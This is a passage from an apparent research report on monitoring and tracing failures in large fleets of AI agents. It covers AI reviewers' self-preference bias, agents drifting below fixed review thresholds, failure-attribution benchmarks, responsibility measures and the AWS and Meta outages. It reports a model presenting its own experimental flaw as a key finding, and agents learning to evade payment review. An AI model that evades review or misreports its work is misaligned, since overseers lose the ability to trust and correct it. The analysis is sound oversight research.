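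### What AI reviewers catch

If people can examine only a tiny share of actions, AI systems have to do most of the reviewing. The results from auto mode are encouraging, but it only checks whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Judging the quality of open-ended work is harder for an AI reviewer.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees when tested on tasks from Epoch's own work. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer would have had to notice that the failures came from the experiment's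 setup, and one prone to the same error would have passed the report.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges for self-preference, the tendency to favour their own work. Eight models from four companies answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The effect remained when the judges had no scoring criteria, and it shrank only slightly when they were told which model wrote each answer.

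*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that earlier tests often confused bias with merit, since a model that writes better answers is right to prefer them. Ansari and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Their results may still have a cause other than self-bias. A model that holds a false belief about a drug will rely on it both when writing answers and when ranking them, and so will favour its own. This is just as bad for oversight, because the checker approves the same mistakes that the agent makes.

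A stronger model is not necessarily a fairer judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant link between the quality of a model's own answers and its bias. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 Fast were close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell good answers from bad but scored its own too low. These are older models, and an owner would have to test each new one. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Panels should reduce self-preference, but they multiply the cost of a review, and models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

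Testing by outsiders can improve an automatic reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode's check with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The check also caught more of the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

### Patterns that no single owner can see

Even a perfect reviewer can miss harm if it has only one owner's records. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents on the same model, and each firm's agents wrongly cancel one order a month on average. An update to the model raises that average by 10%, to 1.1. Because a firm will often see zero or two errors in a month by chance, it would need about 33 years of records to clearly detect the rise.

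Across all the firms, the expected total rises from 10,000 errors a month to 11,000. If the errors are independent, the total typically varies by only about 100 a month by chance, so the rise would be obvious within the first month to anyone with all the records. The ability to detect a small change that affects every firm grows with the square root of the number of firms that pool their data.

In other cases, no record contains an error. In the earlier example of a bank run, each owner sees only one permitted withdrawal that served the client's interests. The harm comes from the total and timing of the withdrawals, which nobody's log shows, so checking each withdrawal more carefully wouldn't help. Reid and colleagues expect failures across whole populations of agents in open environments, where no organisation's own controls can reach them.

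Some organizations have a wider view. A marketplace can count what happens on its own platform, a payment company can follow transfers, and a model provider can compare the customers that use its model. But each sees only its own part, and combining their records would mean sharing confidential business and client data. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for agents' records, with privacy protections designed in from the start, but owners in an open environment could decline to use it.

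### Why fixed thresholds fail

Many monitors use a fixed threshold. A bank might hold every payment above $10,000 for review and let smaller ones through at once. If its agents learn from experience, or if staff adjust their instructions to get work done faster, payments of $9,900 will become more common. This can happen without anyone intending to evade review, because optimising for speed favours payments that skip it.

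The number of held payments then falls, which can look to the bank like better behaviour, even though more money may be moving without review. If a million agents each make one payment of $9,900, they move $9.9 billion without triggering the rule.

There is little direct evidence yet on how often AI agents drift this way, but the incentive exists wherever agents know the threshold for review or can learn it by trial and error. A bank can weaken this incentive by randomly auditing some payments of every size, so that no amount is certain to escape review. It can also limit the combined total its agents can move in an hour, though this works only for agents whose payments the bank can add up.

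### Watching by risk, and limiting what agents can do

Concentrating on the riskiest actions reduces the work more than any other measure. Suppose that 2% of the fleet's actions are irreversible and that these include 90% of the harmful ones. Applying the single monitor only to these two million actions would raise 89 true alarms and 2,000 false ones a day. Twenty-two reviewers could handle them, compared with 1,043 for the whole fleet, but the owner would miss eleven harmful actions a day instead of one.

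That trade-off depends on knowing where the harm is. If only half of the harmful actions were irreversible, the owner would miss about 50 a day. Risk is also harder to judge when agents are connected. An agent that only summarises documents seems safe, but if another agent uses its summaries to approve loans, the summarising agent needs the scrutiny appropriate to a loan decision. Even so, Srikumar and Nguyen, who say most firms now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budget, are right that risk is a better guide.

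Some critics think watching agents is the wrong approach altogether. They would instead limit what agents can do, for example by running them in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to anything important. An agent that can't make payments can't send money to the wrong person, and there are no payments to review, however many copies are running. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that limits matter, but reply that designers can block only the failures somebody predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest.

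The critics are more convincing about harms that are easy to name and hard to undo. A firm that can take payment tools away from most of its agents should do so before it hires reviewers. But useful agents need some access, and each new ability means reconfiguring the sandbox. People also remove limits that slow them down. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Limits on each agent also don't prevent harm that comes from many agents' combined actions. In the bank run, every agent stays within its permissions, and only someone who can count withdrawals across owners could anticipate the run.

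## Can a failure be traced to the agent that caused it?

Some harm will get past any monitor. The owner then has to find out which agent to correct, and in a large fleet, software will have to do most of that work too. In tests on real failures, recent methods usually identify the right agent in about 60% to 80% of cases and the exact step in a third to a half, but some harms are not caused by any single agent.

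### The decisive error

Researchers call this task "failure attribution". A tracer, either a person or a model, reads the record of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. Most later work uses the definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A step is decisive if correcting it and continuing the run from there, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps meet this test, the earliest is the decisive one. The agent that took the decisive step is responsible for the failure.

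In the financial report example, correcting Agent C's misreading of the units would have prevented the failure. Correcting Agent A's summary would also have prevented it, if Agent A had noticed that revenue couldn't have risen a thousandfold. Both steps meet the test, and Agent C's came first.

People often notice a mistake long after it happened. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. One agent's code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. An investigator working backwards from that answer has to go past every agent that only repeated the mistake and stop at the one that misread the code's output.

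*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for systems that include a checker, tracing a failure to the earliest point at which it became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is meant to catch such errors, the run can still recover until the checker lets the error through. The checker is then responsible, even though another agent made the original mistake.

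The answer therefore depends on what each agent was told to do as well as on what happened. If the bank had told Agent A to check the figures, the failure would be Agent A's. If the bank had asked only for a clear summary, the failure would be Agent C's, although the two records could otherwise be identical. The rule helps find a checker that doesn't work, but an owner who corrected only the checker would still have an agent that misreads units. The rule is also hard to apply strictly, because a language model behaves a little differently each time and might recover by luck, so somebody has to decide what each agent should have caught.

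### How often automatic tracing succeeds

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, with the decisive error in each labelled by experts. It has 126 fairly short runs and 58 generally longer ones from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialists. The researchers tested whether a model could identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They gave it the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked it which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

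Those tests relied mainly on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figures are out of date. They were poor even at the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that random guessing identifies the responsible step 19.1% of the time on the short runs, and lists all three of the original methods below that.

The Who&When records made failures harder to trace because they contained only what each agent produced, not what it received. If an agent left out a figure, it may have overlooked it or never received it. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. Their collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the instructions, history and tool results that each agent received. With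 tools for searching these records, GPT-4o identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%.

Without the inputs and the description of the system, the same method scored 54% and 17%. Full records therefore raised step accuracy by only 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%. The tracer also had the right answer to the task, or the result of the software's tests. It scored 59.1% and 26.1% without that information, a condition closer to that of an owner who knows that something went wrong but not what the correct result was.

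Chen and colleagues then let the tracer test its guesses by rerunning parts of the run. It chose up to three steps where the mistake might have happened, replayed the run to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked the next three steps. Step accuracy rose only to 33.3%, and agent accuracy to 66.7%. Three steps are enough to see whether the agent behaves better after the change, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

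Newer models are better at identifying the agent that caused a failure than the step where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several on the Who&When records. On the longer runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. The older Opus 4.8 scored 79% and 39%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 68% and 36%. These percentages are all consistent with a test set of 28 long runs. With so few runs, Opus 4.8's lead on steps would be a single run, and Opus 5's true accuracy on steps could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 54%. On the shorter runs, Opus 5 and Terra found the right step about half the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

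A good method can make up for an older model. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, without showing it the right answer, and identified the responsible agent in 74.1% of the 58 longer runs and the responsible step in 32.8%. Their method works backwards from the failed result to find the information it relied on, marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared, and picks out up to four candidate steps. The model then judges which correction would have saved the run. The method also checks for loops in which agents keep trying something that isn't working. Without this check, step accuracy on the short runs fell from 50% to 33%.

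Zheng and colleagues also found signs that models contain more information about a failure than their answers reveal. They trained probes, the small calculations on a model's internal activity described above, to pick the failing step. On short runs, a small model called Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time when asked, while the probe found it 48% of the time. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled failures. Even so, probes may give owners with access to a model's internals a way to improve tracing with little extra computation.

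### Planted errors are easier to find

The highest scores come from runs in which researchers deliberately inserted the error. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 such runs. To make each one, the researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then added an error. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), so every run has a known cause.

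Guo and colleagues tested their method, BLADE, on 1,044 of the planted failures and all 184 from Who&When. BLADE runs on Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. Jev estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks the most likely handoffs for signs that the receiving agent misread its source or treated a guess as fact. It then reassesses the whole run with those findings as evidence, and can still choose a step that the checks didn't flag.

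Across five groups of runs, BLADE identified the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time on average. On Magentic-One, it found 80.9% of the steps behind planted failures but only 31.0% of the steps behind real ones.

| Failed runs | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 real failures, outputs only | Mainly GPT-4o, simple prompts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
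| 220 real failures, full records | GPT-4o, searching the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| 58 longer real failures | GPT-4o, tracing how errors spread | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| 58 longer real failures | Jev, checking handoffs | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| About 28 longer real failures | Claude Opus 5, simple prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| 811 planted failures | Jev, checking handoffs | 84.0% | 80.9% |

A planted error may be easier to find than a real one because the rest of the run was going well. A real failure often contains several weak decisions, and it may not be obvious which one mattered. Planting an error can also leave a clue. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator's notes still contained the original instruction, so a simple comparison would have exposed the altered step. Guo and colleagues removed these notes before testing.

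Training a tracer on labelled failures also improves its accuracy. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a small specialised model that identified the right agent 81.0% of the time and the right step 63.3%, compared with 54.3% and 32.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, the small model was trained on failures from the same collection as the test failures, and an automated process produced the labels. A bank would need labelled failures from its own agents, and new ones whenever it changed those agents substantially.

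### Long runs and early mistakes

Accuracy generally falls as runs get longer. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading methods on Who&When found the decisive step about 15% of the time in runs of ten steps, and almost never in runs of nearly a hundred. BLADE's accuracy on the planted Magentic-One failures was 78.8% for runs with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% for longer ones.

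Liao and colleagues found a smaller decline. They sorted the 58 longer Who&When runs into six groups by length, from 5 to 16 steps in the shortest group to 113 to 130 in the longest. Their method's step accuracy stayed fairly steady across the groups, though it named the wrong agent more often in some of the longer ones. Each group had only nine to eleven runs, so a few lucky guesses could hide a decline.

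Early mistakes were also harder to trace in TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs. The tracer found the decisive step 52% of the time when that step was in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. A bad plan at the start may not cause visible problems until agents have done a lot of sensible work based on it. The failures in these runs were concentrated in the early steps. If these patterns hold for longer chains of agents, tracing will work worst on the mistakes that affect the most work.

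### When people disagree about the cause

Tracers can also lose marks for reasonable answers. Before Chen and colleagues' three annotators discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They later settled on one answer for every run, so the final labels don't show how uncertain some of them were.

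*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked every faulty step in 289 runs differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have started with a web search blames a different step from an analyst who is happy for them to start by writing code. The paper concludes that tests with one right answer have made models look worse than they are. When the researchers asked a model several times, its answers often matched those of different experts.

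This is a fair criticism of the older scores, but it can't explain all the failures. Planted errors have a known cause, and BLADE still missed 43% of them in a system where agents debate their answers. An owner also has to act on the result. Ranking steps by how many experts blame them, as In and colleagues suggest, would give the owner a short list to check instead of a verdict.

People agree more readily on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined whether the agent or a defect in the task caused failures in software work. Human agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale, and the best automatic judge reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task. The broad answer may be enough for an owner deciding whether to withdraw an agent or rewrite its instructions.

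### Testing a suspected cause

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened without it, but most tracers only read the record of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a record cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose restoring the system to a chosen moment, changing only the suspected cause, and running it forward.

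Restoring a system exactly can be surprisingly difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp simulated a system whose tools failed at random, saved it at 24 points, and restored it from apparently perfect copies. When the tools failed 5% of the time, the restored system behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 cases, and at 20% it did so in 20. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would not have noticed the problem. The saved state had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that too removed all the differences.

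A fixed procedure, not a language model, made the decisions in this experiment, and the final results never changed. The experiment doesn't show how often investigators blame the wrong agent, but it does show that they need to check a re-run against the original before relying on it. A bank that rents its model over the internet may be unable to make the model repeat its answers exactly, and it can't undo payments to other companies. It would have to test its suspicions on a simulated copy, which may lack some of the original conditions.

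### From one failure to a fleet's failures

Tracing failures by hand would be far too slow for a large fleet. Jiang and colleagues report that diagnosing one failure often takes from several minutes to tens of minutes. In the earlier monitoring example, a billion agents produced 99,000 true alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, tracing them would take 33,000 hours of work a day, or about 4,100 full-time investigators.

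Software could trace failures cheaply. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE cost $1.90 for all 1,228 runs. At that rate, tracing 99,000 failures a day would cost about $150. BLADE checks at most two sources for each step, so the number of handoff checks grows in proportion to the length of the run, not its square. In the groups where it was compared with a method that examined every handoff, BLADE made 13% to 23% as many checks, and it matched or beat that method's accuracy in three of them. Wrong answers are therefore a much bigger obstacle than the number of failures.

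Having many failures can make tracing easier. Zhang and colleagues found their methods more useful for finding patterns across many runs than for explaining a single one. Suppose a document reader causes 1,000 failures in a system of four agents, and a tracer is right 66% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the other three agents, it will attribute about 660 failures to the document reader and about 113 to each of the others. The owner can then correct the document reader's design without knowing exactly what happened in each run.

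This works only if the tracer's errors are scattered across different agents. A tracer that usually misses early mistakes and blames a later agent will repeat that error over a thousand runs, and the owner will confidently correct the wrong design. The method also doesn't help after a rare disaster, when there is only one run to study.

The tests also give the tracer an easier problem than a fleet would. Each has a handful of agents, one record and one result known to be wrong. In a fleet, an agent may inherit a damaged file from a job that finished last week. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. The record of a failed repair may therefore show an agent working properly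 on code that an earlier job had damaged.

Engineers have benchmarks for finding the root causes of cloud software outages across many connected programs. None of the tests discussed here does the same for thousands of language-model agents with different owners.

### Harms with no single cause

Even with better records and models, a failure can't be traced to one agent if no single agent caused it. Suppose a company's account holds $100,000 and the company needs $60,000 for wages tonight. Two agents, P and Q, each wrongly pay out $50,000, and the wages don't go through. Correcting either agent alone would still have left only $50,000, too little for the wages, so neither error is decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

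Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each of several events was enough to produce the result. Other rules for choosing a culprit don't solve the problem. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, P alone would be at fault if it paid first, because the wages could not go out after that payment. Wang and colleagues allow for failures that no single correction can prevent, and choose the correction that reduces the failure most. But correcting either agent would cut the shortfall from $60,000 to $10,000, so the two agents tie under this rule.

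Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They ask how much else would have had to be different before one agent's action made the difference:

**degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)**

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's action decisive. For P, k is 1, because P's payment would have been decisive if Q had acted correctly. P and Q therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election that one candidate wins 11–0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before each remaining vote for the winner became decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, while each majority voter in a 6–5 election has a degree of 1.

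With a very large number of agents, the degrees of responsibility can become tiny. Suppose a bank fails if 100,000 clients withdraw their money on the same day, and a million clients' agents do so. At least 900,000 of the agents would have had to act differently for any one withdrawal to matter, so each agent's degree of responsibility is about one in 900,000. An investigator looking for an agent with substantial responsibility would find none. But if all the agents were copies of one design, the investigator could focus on correcting the design. Changing it would have prevented the run, so the design has a degree of 1. If a hundred companies had designed the agents separately, there might be no single design whose change would have prevented the run.

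Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which also depends on what an agent knew. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had that chance of firing the fatal shot. By this definition, an agent that withdraws one client's deposit with no reason to expect a million others to do the same would deserve very little blame, even if its withdrawal was the last one the bank could survive.

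### Dividing a loss

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are awkward for dividing a bill. Shares based on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, always add up to the total. To calculate them, an investigator imagines that every agent acted properly, then adds the real mistakes one at a time and notes which one brings about the harm. The investigator does this for every possible order and averages the results.

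Suppose Agent C misreads a figure, and Agents A and D each send it to a client in a separate document without checking it as they were supposed to. One false document is enough for a $60,000 fine, and a second doesn't increase the fine.

| Order in which the mistakes are added | Mistake that brings about the fine |
|---|---|
| C, A, D | A |
| C, D, A | D |
| A, C, D | C |
| D, C, A | C |
| A, D, C | C |
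| D, A, C | C |

Agent C's mistake brings about the fine in four of the six orders, so its share is $40,000. Agents A and D have shares of $10,000 each. Under the decisive-error definition, only Agent C would be to blame. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give Agent C a degree of 1 and the other two a degree of 1/2 each, since Agent A's mistake would have mattered if Agent D had made the check.

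The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. The investigator has to know what would have happened under every combination of mistakes, and with n agents there are 2^n combinations. Thirty agents have more than a billion, which would take 34 years to test at one second each. If any of the agents behave randomly, each combination needs several tests.

Investigators can estimate the shares by sampling some of the orders. If the agents are identical copies, only the number that made the mistake matters, so a million copies need about a million tests, and each copy has the same share. Even an estimate requires a system that can be re-run and an agreed account of what each agent should have done. If Agents A and D had had no duty to check the figure, for example, Agent C's share would be the full $60,000.

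### The problem of many hands

Human organisations have the same difficulty. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it may be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing safety devices, poor testing and slow responses to early reports all contributed.

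Thompson replied that responsibility should stay with individuals. Officials answer for what they helped to cause unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion, and sharing responsibility with others doesn't eliminate it. This works for a bank where a manager ignored warnings about Agent C. It helps less with the bank run, where every owner could honestly say they had no way of knowing what the others' agents would do.

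Others hold the organisation itself responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group with settled ways of forming judgements and making decisions can be an agent in its own right. A bank fits that description, so it can be held responsible for what its AI agents do even if no employee did anything seriously wrong. A network of AI agents that nobody planned probably doesn't fit it, because the network has no procedure for making group decisions and no one who can change its behaviour.

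A more practical response is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. If the bank makes one person responsible for the finished report and gives that person the authority to stop it, it is clear who should have prevented the error, even when its causes are tangled. Chen and colleagues' rule about checkers is similar, since it applies only where a designer has given an agent the job of checking. Liability, meaning who pays, is a separate question that depends on linking each agent to its principal. When the agents belong to strangers, nobody has the authority to make one person responsible for the combined result.

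## What do microservice failures show?

Companies such as Meta and Amazon already run very large numbers of narrow programs that depend on one another. In a microservice architecture, engineers split a big application into small services, each with one job, such as storing photos or checking passwords. The services call one another through fixed interfaces, and the operator runs many identical copies, or instances, of each. Most of these services are ordinary code, without the added unpredictability of a language model, so their failures give some idea of how much trouble comes just from having many connected programs.

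### How many services, and how many connections

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) reports that on 21 December 2022, Meta ran applications such as Facebook and Instagram on 18,500 active services, with more than 12 million instances. That number of instances is about two-fifths of IDC's estimate for active AI agents worldwide in 2025. It had almost doubled in the previous 22 months, so Meta's system may well be much larger now.

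The services were sparsely connected. Huye and colleagues found 393,622 connections out of 342 million possible ones, counting each direction separately, or about one in 870. A summary line in the paper gives a lower count, "over 180,000", without saying which services it covers. It can't cover only the ordinary services, because the averages reported for those allow at most about 140,000. The averages for all services fit the lower count better than the higher one. By either count, services averaged roughly 10 to 20 connections each. That is closer to the fleet in the earlier model where each agent has a few links than to the one where every pair is linked, although a count from one day can't show how connections grow as engineers add services.

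Nobody planned this network as a whole. Each development team at Meta decides how to build and maintain its own services, and the layout changes daily. Over 22 months, the teams introduced 180,000 new service names, about 270 a day, and later retired 89.7% of them. Much of this turnover came from a platform that hosts machine-learning models and gives each its own service name. On an average day, the platform accounted for 60% of all services.

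Of the ordinary services seen during the period, 40% existed throughout and 7.7% disappeared within a week, compared with 54% that disappeared within a week on the model-hosting platform and a similar special case. The short-lived model services are probably the closest thing in the study to narrow AI agents. If agents come and go at that rate, a map of which agents call which will soon be out of date. The growth in instances also came mainly from new services rather than extra copies of old ones, which means more work for an owner who has to test each design.

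### What tracing loses

Meta uses distributed tracing to find out which services handled a request. The system gives the request an identifier, and each service passes it on with every call it makes. Each service also records when it starts and finishes its work. Software later assembles the records with the same identifier into a trace. For example, when a user opens the notifications tab in one of Meta's apps, the typical trace of the resulting background work contains 498 pieces of work by 13 services.

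Meta can't practically record everything. For requests about managing advertisements, it traced one in 10,000 and also capped the amount of data. Even with similar sampling across the company, 30 days of traces took up 13.1 petabytes.

Many of the traces are incomplete. A path through the services can stop short because a service has reached its data limit, the system has dropped some records, or a service has no tracing code. In one set of traces, from a service that ranks items such as posts, 80% of the paths that reached the third level ended early, and Huye and colleagues could not reconstruct what came after. Most of these traces were shallower than that, so the loss mainly affected the longest paths. Some traces also begin partway through a request, leaving out the services that handled it first.

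In the tests of tracing failures among language-model agents, the tracer usually received a record of the whole run, but its accuracy still tended to fall on longer runs. With records like Meta's, the most evidence would be missing from the long chains that are already hardest to trace. Meta had the authority to inspect its own services, so many of the gaps in its records came from limits on storage and effort.

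### How the AWS outage began

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted into the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database service that many other services rely on. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into the numerical addresses of machines.

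AWS used two kinds of program to keep DynamoDB's addresses up to date. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan, listing the machines that should receive traffic. Enactors then put the plans into effect. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres so that the system would keep working if one of them failed. In the region around Northern Virginia, the following happened:

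1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan already in force, and began to apply it. It met unusually long delays and kept retrying.
2. The Planner went on working and produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor picked up one of the newest plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The second Enactor then started a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
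5. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just become the live one. This removed every machine's address from DynamoDB's main entry.

The deletion happened at 11:48 PM Pacific time. It left the system in a state that stopped any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

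Every program had followed its rules. The Planner made plans, the delayed Enactor checked its plan and retried, and the second Enactor applied a newer plan and deleted old ones. The flaw was in the rules, which required an Enactor to check its plan only once, before a job that could take a long time. A second check just before writing would probably have prevented the outage, as would a clean-up rule that protected the live plan.

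The flaw required two Enactors and unlucky timing, so testing one Enactor, or two running at normal speed, would not have exposed it. The earlier count of 55 kinds of pair among ten designs therefore understates the work of testing, since a pair may work correctly a million times and fail when one of them is slow. AWS had added the extra copies to make the system more reliable, but two of them interfered with each other.

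Engineers identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage by 12:38 AM, 50 minutes after it began. They had quickly found the broken part, but not necessarily the sequence of events that broke it. The late overwrite is the obvious candidate for the decisive error, as defined for language-model agents. But identifying the Enactor that made it would have been little use, because AWS would need to change the design that all three Enactors share.

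### Why the repair was not enough

Engineers had restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM, but the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours, mainly because of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers.

A management program in EC2 holds a lease on each physical machine and has to check in with the machine every few minutes, using a process that depends on DynamoDB. During the DNS failure, the leases gradually expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that renewals timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The program kept working but made no progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

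AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the machines running the program, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM.

The delay had created a backlog of network settings, so new virtual servers started up without working connections. A separate monitoring program tested servers and the load balancers that distribute traffic among them, and automatically removed any that failed from service. It began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the test, went out of service, passed the next test and came back. This extra work slowed the monitoring program, which triggered other automatic rules that removed still more capacity. These false alarms did more harm than the faults the monitor was meant to detect. At 9:36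 AM, engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

A different safeguard failed at AWS's support site. Engineers had designed the site to bypass an account-data service if the service stopped responding. During the outage, the service responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems. A safeguard that checks only for a response would also miss the error in the financial report example, where Agent C returns a figure on time and in the right format but a thousand times too large.

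### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The lease collapse resembles what engineers call a metastable failure, in which a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state and the system's own behavior keeps it there. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple case in which a server can answer 35 requests per time step and clients normally send 30. If a request gets no answer within four steps, the client sends it again.

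After a small surge in demand, the queue shrinks by five requests a step and the system recovers. But once the queue holds more than about 140 requests, a new request waits longer than four steps, so the client sends it at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 requests a step and can answer only 35, even though real demand has gone back to 30. In the simulation, a large enough surge left a backlog that kept growing after the surge ended, and the server wasted much of its capacity on repeats of requests it had already answered. In a similar simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

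The client and the server each behave sensibly on their own. The client resends an unanswered request because the first one may have got lost, and the server answers requests in order. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such loops "sins of composition". Engineers can break this one by making clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or by having the server answer first-time requests before repeats.

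For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These failures included at least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. Such failures can be severe. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. Companies usually publish reports only on serious incidents, so the study can't show how common these failures are.

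Huang and colleagues treat metastable failure as a form of overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think overload is a symptom rather than the cause, and describe an incident at a large gaming platform where, instead of overload, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. If they are right, an owner who watches only for overload will miss some of these failures.

Owners often run systems close to this danger because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its owner adds a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

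Oversight can have the same weakness. In the earlier monitoring example, eleven human reviewers were enough because of a second automatic check. If that check failed, the reviewers would face about 100,000 alarms a day but could handle only roughly 1,060. If the agents also retried each action awaiting approval, they would set off more alarms, and the backlog could keep growing even after the check was working again. A cap on refusals, like the one in Anthropic's auto mode, would help.

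Metastable failures also complicate the idea of a root cause. The researchers who introduced the term regard the loop that sustains the failure, not the event that triggered it, as the root cause (quoted in Brooker, 2021). Many events could start the same loop, so fixing the loop prevents more outages than fixing any one trigger. At AWS, any failure that cut off DynamoDB for a couple of hours might have led to the same collapse in EC2. A tracer that looks for the earliest decisive error would identify the late overwrite and might miss the leases. AWS promised to address both by fixing the flaw in the Enactors and building tests of how the lease program recovers.

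### How well AI finds the root cause

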